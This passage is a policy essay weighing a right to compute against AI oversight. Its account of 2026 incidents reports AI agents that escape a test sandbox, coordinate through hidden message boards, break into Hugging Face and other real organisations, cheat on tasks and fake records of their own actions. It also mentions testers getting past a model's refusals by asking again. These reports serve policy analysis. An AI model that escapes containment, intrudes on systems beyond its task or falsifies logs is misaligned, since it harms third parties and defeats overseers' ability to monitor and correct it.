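Supporters of a right to compute can accept this formula but argue that F is larger than it looks, because early rules tend to stay and spread. Supporters of oversight respond that M could be enormous, because some of the harms are irreversible.

There is also a practical reason to put the burden of proof on AI developers. They hold the evidence, because they control the models, the training records and the logs of what the models did. The most serious incident of 2026 shows how much the available evidence depends on what developers choose to share.

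### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use a computer and work through a long task without a person directing each step. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of flawed software. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and kept them in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

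Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, found a way to leave messages for one another and got out onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, without being told to, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They ran their own commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's longer technical report adds that they downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure.

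METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, which carried more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway.

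OpenAI and METR describe the agents' motive slightly differently. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were searching for solutions to their tasks, while METR found that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the test was scored. Most already had the right answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scoring program would check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

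This is strong evidence that a group of AI agents can break into a real company without anyone asking them to, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. Nobody appears to have been hurt, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, though many of their runs had already ended by then. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). In the logs, the agents were trying to pass a test, and there is no sign that they planned to harm people.

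OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software used in its customers' versions cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. That is reassuring about OpenAI's products, but every model is trained and tested before it becomes one. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that applied only once a model was sold would not have covered it, which supports Sastry and colleagues' argument for oversight during development.

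The word "outlier" is also a little generous, because OpenAI had several warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, and the people on call advised that it didn't need to stop.
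- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They made repairs, and hacking tests resumed two days later.

OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI's later review found that some of this behaviour grew more common during training, where successful cheating had sometimes earned agents a reward. That makes bad luck a less convincing explanation.

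### Who holds the records

METR's investigation was unusually open, but OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and they had so many logs to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except what the report points out.

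In a footnote, METR admits that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. It stands by its findings. But unlike a government inspector with a legal right of entry, an investigator who needs an invitation has a reason to soften criticism.

The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents managed to falsify records. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it had, in which an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions. These were small tests. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The statements may refer to different logs. If a law let courts or regulators rely on such records, someone would have to establish which ones an agent can alter.

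The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. If government has to prove a restriction is necessary, it needs that kind of access to make its case.

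The incident also shows a gap in the idea of punishing harmful acts while leaving tools unregulated. The main federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the intrusion. A prosecutor would therefore struggle to find a guilty person, though Hugging Face could perhaps sue for negligence.

### Three more break-ins at Anthropic's tests

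OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

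In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. At some point it recognised in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after concluding that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into the third organisation but stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

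Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model doesn't behave as its developer wants. This seems fair for the research model but only partly fair for Opus 4.7. Anthropic notes that the newest model behaved best, but warns that three uncontrolled incidents can't show that newer models are safer.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Some tests gave a model far more opportunity to reach a real system than others, so that figure shouldn't be treated as an accident rate. The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic found them only because another company's accident had prompted a search.

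All these break-ins happened while developers were testing their models for safety. A law that required more testing of dangerous abilities would also require more runs with the safeguards switched off, so it would have to set standards for containing the tests. Supporters of licensing rarely mention this drawback of putting the burden of proof on developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic ran these tests on large developers' systems, and the OpenAI agents that did most of the damage used far more computing than an ordinary user would buy. The incidents therefore support rules on how big developers contain and monitor their models, but give almost no support to limits on what an individual may own. They bear on private machines only indirectly, because OpenAI expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable abilities soon.

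### What the hacking tests measure

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models' hacking ability on a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

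A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and had completed a second network, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the apparent doubling could be partly chance.

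The larger problem is that no security staff defend these networks. The model also starts with access to them and isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The Hugging Face intrusion provides some evidence on that question, because Hugging Face was a working company with real security, though hundreds of agents took part.

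AISI also tracks the length, in human working time, of the longest hacking tasks that models complete at least 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its earlier estimate of 8 months. Newer models then exceeded both trends. The estimate for the longest tasks depends on only six examples, so the direction of change is much more certain than the speed.

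Sceptics have a good point about the publicity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, which makes Anthropic's dramatic warnings about its own model look exaggerated. AISI's results fit this, since GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. But if two companies have models with these abilities, the argument weakens the claim that Mythos was special, not the concern about hacking. Later models have improved further. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, against 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on that evaluation, so it isn't fully independent.

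The results for downloadable models matter most for private machines. On the simulated company network, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11, at an estimated cost of $46 a run. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse but cost only $1.19. DeepSeek occasionally refused a task, but the testers overcame this by asking again a few times. Anyone could afford such an attack, but this evidence suggests it would usually fail, even against an undefended network.

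### A trial in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons are the most common example of a catastrophe that AI might help someone cause. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether chatbots help beginners with the practical work. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to a group of 77 who could use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, or to a group of 76 who had only the internet. For eight weeks, everyone worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

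The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial can't show that AI makes no difference, because so few people succeeded in either group. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they got, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they combined the results for all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So, at least for novices using those models, AI probably gives a modest benefit rather than a very large one.

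*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result for work done on a computer. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. However, the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the study had just 57 novices, none of whom used laboratory equipment.

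Together, the studies suggest that AI in 2025 could supply much of the knowledge but little of the manual skill. Neither tested what a trained biologist could do with AI, which may be the more serious danger. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and models have improved since. The trial may still be a fair guide to what people can now run privately, because the best downloadable models have probably caught up with the general ability of the leading models of mid-2025. It is less clear whether they have caught up in biology.

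The same trial could win a case for either side, depending on who has the burden of proof. If a state had to prove that a limit on AI was necessary to prevent biological attacks, the developer would point out that the main result showed no significant difference. The state would point out that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the odds if the developer had to prove that its model was safe.

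### How far the experts disagree

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the closest thing to an official review of the evidence. It records wide disagreement about whether people might lose control of AI systems. Some experts find the idea implausible, while others think it likely enough to need serious attention. Published in February, before the Hugging Face incident, the report said that current systems lacked the abilities that loss of control would require but were improving in relevant ways.

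Numerical forecasts differ just as much. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median estimate was 12 per cent among AI specialists and about 2 per cent among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates.

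Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think it is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over several decades while people stayed in charge. They expect AI to bring change at a similar pace, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes can kill. They also think companies have good commercial reasons not to deploy AI they can't control.

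Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email can't distinguish a salesman from a fraudster, so an email filter is a better place to stop the fraud. They therefore prefer to make society more resilient rather than restrict who may have AI.

The events of July partly support them. Better passwords, faster alerts and a properly sealed test environment, all ordinary security measures, would have prevented much of the damage. But the commercial incentive they rely on did not help, because OpenAI wasn't deploying the prototype to anyone. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not protect against a model that causes harm inside the company that built it.

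In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project made a related objection, that AI could speed up AI research itself, which a company can do without waiting for anyone else to adopt its products. Later that year, members of the two camps agreed in a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that an AI able to do practically everything people can do would not be a normal technology, though they still disagreed about how soon one might exist. They also agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are worthwhile. The disagreement about the size of the risk therefore matters less for disclosure rules than for licences, pauses and limits on ownership.

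### A break-even calculation

Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and removes a fifth of the risk of an accident that would cost $1 trillion. These are round numbers for illustration. The rule pays for itself when the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

yearly risk × 1/5 × $1 trillion > $1 billion

Dividing $1 billion by $200 billion gives 0.5 per cent. If the chance of the accident is above 0.5 per cent a year, or one in 200, the rule is worth having. The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

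| Size of the loss | Rule removes 5% of the risk | Rule removes 20% | Rule removes 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| $10 trillion | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

Each percentage is the yearly risk at which a $1 billion rule breaks even. Nobody knows which column applies to any real rule, because nobody has measured how much audits or pre-release tests reduce the chance of a disaster. A rule that doesn't reduce that chance isn't worth $1 billion however large the loss would be, yet supporters of oversight tend to argue about the size of the loss.

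Estimates of the risk can easily fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose one group of experts puts the yearly risk of the $1 trillion accident at 5 per cent and another puts it at 0.01 per cent. A legislator who gives the more worried group only a 10 per cent chance of being right gets a weighted average of about 0.51 per cent, just enough to justify the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such probabilities have no sound basis and that averaging them gives too much influence to whoever names the most alarming figure. But if the legislator refuses to use any number, the decision depends on which side has the burden of proof.

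The $1 billion probably covers things like staff, auditors and paperwork, but not the value lost when products arrive late or never. If each year's new models are worth $40 billion to the public in their first year, and the rule delays all of them by three months, the cost rises by $10 billion and the break-even risk rises from 0.5 to 5.5 per cent. A disclosure rule delays almost nothing, so the 0.5 per cent figure may suit it. A licence or a pause needs a far higher risk, or a far larger loss, to justify it.

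Liberty is harder to include, because the people who value it most don't think it can be traded against other benefits. Someone could accept that inspecting every home computer would pass the test in the table and still think the government shouldn't do it. The strict test in Montana's Act reflects that view, since a restriction can do more good than harm and still fail because a milder one would have worked. Supporters of oversight can similarly object that the people harmed in an accident never agreed to the risk, and that a large total benefit to other people doesn't compensate them.

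Some losses also have no sensible price. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 2 per cent is about 0.03 per cent a year and the specialists' 12 per cent is about 0.16 per cent. If the loss were $10 trillion and the rule removed a fifth of the risk, the rule would break even at an annual risk of 0.05 per cent, which is between the two forecasts. But a tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people, and almost any value placed on their lives would make the loss many times larger and justify the rule on either forecast. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, even an absurd rule is justified as long as it has any chance of helping.

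Nuclear regulators avoid part of this problem by setting a limit on the risk. The American regulator aims to keep serious damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers estimate that frequency from how often each pump and valve fails. Nobody can yet make such a calculation for a frontier model.

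## Who gains power under each approach

Advocates of a right to compute fear a government that decides who may use powerful computers, while advocates of oversight fear a few AI companies that nobody can control. Both fears are reasonable, and a law that reduces one danger can easily increase the other.

### Licences and the companies that hold them

England licensed printing, with some gaps, until 1695. The Licensing Act of 1662 required approval before publication and was meant to cut the number of master printers to twenty. Officers of the Stationers' Company, the book trade's guild, could search for illegal presses. This system let the government censor books and protected licensed printers from competitors.

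Supporters of the right to compute expect a similar bargain between officials and large AI companies. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established companies often seek regulation because it keeps new ones out. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license the most capable AI models. But OpenAI and Meta both opposed California's SB 1047 the following year, although the bill would have applied mainly to big developers. So large companies don't welcome every costly rule, though they may well prefer rules they helped write.

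Advanced chips already need export licences, and the recent history of those licences supports the fear of favouritism. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. When Huang resigned in November 2026, President Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate him, and it did. A start-up that needs a licence can't count on that kind of help. A licence for training models could come with published criteria and deadlines, which would leave less room for lobbying.

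### Who owns the computing power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI could help a small group seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do most of that work, a group that controlled them would need far fewer people. A company's leaders might also train a model to be secretly loyal to them and sell it to armies and government departments.

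The paper recommends that outsiders check models for hidden loyalties. But it lists heads of state among the people who might seize power this way, so it offers little support for putting all advanced AI under government control. Its argument also depends on systems much more capable than today's.

Nvidia and TSMC dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) examined who owns the finished machines, using data on about 500 large systems. Companies' share of the computing power in the sample rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, and about three-quarters of the sample's total was in the United States. The sample covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so these figures are rough. In the wider cloud market, Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over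 60 per cent of spending in 2025, though that includes ordinary storage and web hosting.

Both sides can use these figures. Governments own too little of this hardware to match the largest companies, so they would have to rely on law to restrain those companies. But an official who could block a handful of companies would control nearly all frontier development, which makes a licensing power more dangerous than in an industry with thousands of firms. A right to compute would protect those companies from the official without giving anyone else more computing power. Critics cited by Gizmodo expect large corporations to benefit most because the laws limit what states and cities can do about their projects.

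### What the rules cost a small developer

Much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. If staff, auditors and paperwork cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 20 per cent for one with $10 million. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set up the quality-management system that the planned AI Act would require for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants.

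The best evidence on how such costs affect competition comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They mostly kept the biggest ones, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, which largely benefited Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it persisted among advertising suppliers, the category regulators watched most closely.

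That privacy law applies to a corner shop with a mailing list, whereas frontier laws exempt small developers through compute and revenue thresholds. Europe also exempts many companies that adapt somebody else's model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, such a company generally takes on a model provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training run. For a model at the 10^25 threshold, renting chips for that much compute would cost nearly $5 million, so most small companies that adapt models avoid those duties.

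Safety rules that exempt companies with low revenue could still hurt small developers indirectly. Many build on open-weight models, and a large company that faces liability or a delay for publishing one may decide not to. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, or how much California's SB 53 costs developers of any size.

### How a data centre checks its customers

The newest American rule on computing power concerns remote access to supercomputing, not safety testing. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

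On 16 November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule to stop such rentals, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the details. In practice, a data centre abroad that uses American-controlled chips would go through these steps:

1. It finds out who owns each customer, up to the ultimate parent company, and where that parent has its headquarters.
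2. If the headquarters are in Macau or one of 22 listed countries, including China and Russia, it adds up the computing power it provides to that company, including capacity at linked data centres.
3. If the total is above 12 million units of "total processing performance", the chips need a licence for that use.
4. The chip's seller keeps records of the data centre's checks. If the data centre won't supply enough information, the seller has to resolve the problem before shipping.
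5. If a customer's use crosses the line later, the data centre needs authorisation even for chips it already has.

Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 16 bits:

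- 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip
- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips
- 760 × 1.26 × 10^22 ≈ 10^25 operations a year at 40 per cent utilisation

The chip count fits the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats from TechCrunch. So the rule covers foreign customers that could train a model at Europe's threshold within about a year. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the rule's limit notably low, because President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which the new rule replaces, let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

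The rule intrudes on the privacy of more people than it targets. A data centre operator can't know which customers have Chinese owners without asking, and WilmerHale notes that the operator may also have to ask about its customers' customers. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as software that ranks videos in an app. To use this exemption, an operator has to know what its customer is running, which is more intrusive than knowing who owns the customer.

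Supporters of these checks can reply that renting 750 chips for a year costs about $13 million, so a provider could question only its biggest customers if it also looked for small accounts that share an owner.

For people who fear licensing, how the Commerce Department made the rule is more worrying than what the rule says. The department had backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over rented computing, and issued the rule even though the bill didn't become law. It also maintains that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks as a claim that the new rule had been there all along. Congress may soon supply the missing authority through another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, which includes limits on remote access.

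### How a server finds a chip

Ownership checks don't help if somebody smuggles the chips to China, so Congress has also considered ways to locate them. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* explains the main method, in which a server in a known place sends a message to the chip and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be much more than 1,000 kilometres away by cable. A smuggler who delays the answer can only make the chip look farther away. Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted by TechSpot, says the method can identify the country a chip is in.

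The chip also has to prove its identity, for example by signing its response with a secret key stored inside it. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen.

The US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, would make the Commerce Department set standards for such checks, but drafts have differed on how strict the standards should be. A July 2025 draft, posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), listed on-site audits and written certifications as alternatives to signal timing. The version a House committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 required neither tracking technology nor remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

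By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. An American who keeps a chip at home would have nothing to report. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft it examined excluded consumer hardware.

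The chip industry and the bill's supporters disagree about whether chip tracking works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called it "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who used to design chips, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says working prototypes exist on H100 chips. It thinks opponents have set an impossible condition by demanding proof on a global scale before any law requires the technology.

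### Kill switches and Nvidia's position

Being able to turn off a chip gives a government control over it, beyond the information it gets from knowing the chip's location. Foster's original plan included both location tracking and a way to disable chips. He told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed under export controls.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024) describes a chip that would check for a digitally signed licence with an expiry date, and would run slowly or not at all without a valid one. The licence would need regular renewal, so whoever held the signing key could disable a lawful owner's machine by not signing a renewal, without going to court. The AI Kill Switch Act instead requires a developer to be able to stop its own model, and leaves the chips working.

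Nvidia rejected hardware controls in August 2025. "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," it wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, pointing out that its processors are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. Nvidia had commercial reasons to say so. Chinese regulators had just summoned its executives to ask whether its H20 chips could be tracked, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

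The security objection is still serious, and Nvidia's main example, the Clipper chip, is a good one. In 1993 the US government proposed that telephones use an encryption chip to which officials would hold spare keys. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the government's access, and the government later dropped the plan. A flaw in a disabling mechanism could be worse, because an attacker might use it to shut down hospitals and power companies at once. Supporters have partly accepted the objection. The draft that CSIS examined required the Commerce Department to make sure the mandated mechanisms created no exploitable weaknesses, and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

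Nvidia's statement allowed for software that customers choose to use. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) explains that an owner can turn off a phone-finding app and its maker can repair it, but nobody can turn off or repair a control built into the hardware. Nvidia's location tool, Fleet Intelligence, is this kind of software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as an open-source program on the customer's servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia, without changing anything. On the two newest generations of chips, but not the H100's generation, it also confirms cryptographically that the chip is genuine.

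The tool was voluntary at first. By early November 2026, cloud companies in South-East Asia reportedly had to join if they wanted official partner status, and on 30 November Nvidia made it compulsory for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Customers who must install the tool to keep buying chips have little choice left, and customer choice was half of Nvidia's argument for software. The requirement doesn't contradict Nvidia's 2025 statement, though, because the program can't switch a chip off. Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors but hasn't said what happens to a company that refuses (TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

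### Refusal by a private company

Nvidia announced that requirement the day before its chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress, and before any law required it. A right to compute like Montana's would not protect a cloud company that objected, because the restriction came from a supplier rather than the government.

Nvidia has reportedly told cloud providers to sell no more than 49 per cent of their services to Chinese customers under new contracts. The Financial Times cited five unnamed sources, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026). If the report is true, one company has set a worldwide limit on who can rent its chips, without publishing the limit or offering a way to appeal it.

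Americans can lose access too. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon's cloud business stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with conservatives, saying Parler had failed to remove threats of violence. Parler went offline, and a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service. Montana's Act would not have given Parler a claim against Amazon either.

The Constitution offers some protection when officials pressure a company to refuse someone service. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing somebody's speech. Montana's Act might add a little protection, since it covers administrative practices as well as formal rules. But a company that acts to please Congress or avoid a future law has usually not been coerced.

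A legislature could require cloud companies to serve every lawful customer on equal terms, as telephone companies must. That would protect a small developer from Amazon, but it would also limit what Amazon may do with its own computers. Supporters who base the right to compute on property rights would find that hard to accept.

### Data centres and local control

Montana's definition of computational resources includes "infrastructure", so the Act protects the owner of a large data centre as well as the owner of a laptop. The Local Solutions Support Center (LSSC) objects that most right-to-compute bills would set a very high legal standard for any local government action that restricts AI. But it doesn't count state bans on data centres as abusive, although these also override local control when a town wants a data centre.

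The conflict grew sharper on 3 November 2026, when voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres. Sources disagree about how many:

- Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) says nearly 40.
- National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41, of which 40 went in favour of limits.
- Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gives 45, using early results from a tracking website.
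- Chen, in *Election results 2026*, relays Ballotpedia's count of at least 50, which covers ballots throughout 2026. Of the 47 decided by 4 November, 46 favoured limits.

The sources differ partly because of timing, and probably also because they count different things as data-centre measures. They agree that the industry's only win was in Harwood, a small town in North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for large industrial projects. Capital B overstates the effect of the other measures by saying that they all banned construction or halted planned projects. National Law Review found that many were narrower, and that the most common type capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts.

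Twenty-five megawatts can power roughly 15,000 to 19,000 H100 chips, depending on how much electricity goes to cooling. With 16,000 chips, a company could perform 10^26 operations in about six months, so towns that adopted a 25-megawatt cap were not trying to stop frontier AI. Voters in Ohio worried mainly about electricity bills, along with noise, pollution, water and secrecy (WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026)).

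None of the ten states has a general right to compute, but Montana's Act shows what might happen to such measures in a state that did. Its exception for data-centre nuisances covers, roughly, substantial and unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land, or with a right the public shares. Constant fan noise or generator smoke can qualify, but higher electricity bills and a developer's refusal to say who will use the building almost certainly don't.

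A Montana town that capped data centres at 25 megawatts would therefore have to argue for another compelling interest, such as a reliable grid, and show that nothing milder would work. A data centre owner could point, as a milder alternative, to a 2026 Oklahoma law that makes electricity companies charge large users for the costs they cause, which Brennen describes in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. The cap would probably fail unless the town could prove that its grid couldn't carry the load at any price. A 180-day pause to study the problem would have a better chance.

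The two movements are most likely to conflict in Ohio. Voters there approved about 20 of the November measures, while HB 392, the state's right-to-compute bill, would bind local governments. In Trenton, 80 per cent of voters backed a city charter amendment banning data centres above 25 megawatts. If HB 392 became law, the city could defend the ban under the bill's clause on critical infrastructure.

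Trenton would also have a constitutional argument. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern themselves, and a state law overrides their local safety and zoning rules only if it is a "general law". In *Canton v. State* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court held that a statute isn't a general law if it merely limits what cities may legislate, and it let Canton keep its restrictions on manufactured homes. HB 392's main provision limits what governments may do and sets no rule for citizens, so it might fail that test. The state would answer that the bill also regulates AI in critical infrastructure. Conserve Ohio, a campaign group, is collecting signatures for an amendment to the state constitution that would prohibit large data centres everywhere in Ohio, and no statute could override that amendment.

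Local limits on data centres may weaken the big technology companies less than supporters hope. Ohio projects that already have permits will largely go ahead, according to WVXU. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans across the country have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expect to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. According to National Law Review, existing data centres are likely to become more valuable and command higher rents, because new limits make competing sites slower and harder to build. A small developer that rents its chips would pay those higher rents.

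## Rules under which both could stand

The two sides are mostly worried about different machines, so one set of laws could protect private computers and still regulate frontier developers. Barkley and Chinault's main example is a family with a home server. Sastry and colleagues want controls on data-centre AI chips, which they estimate made up less than 1 per cent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule limited to those chips would leave almost every computer unaffected.

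Each side has also conceded something. Montana's Act provides for risk policies for AI that runs critical infrastructure, and Sastry and colleagues accept that controls should exclude consumer machines. The hard part is turning those concessions into rules that don't expand or collapse after a few years.

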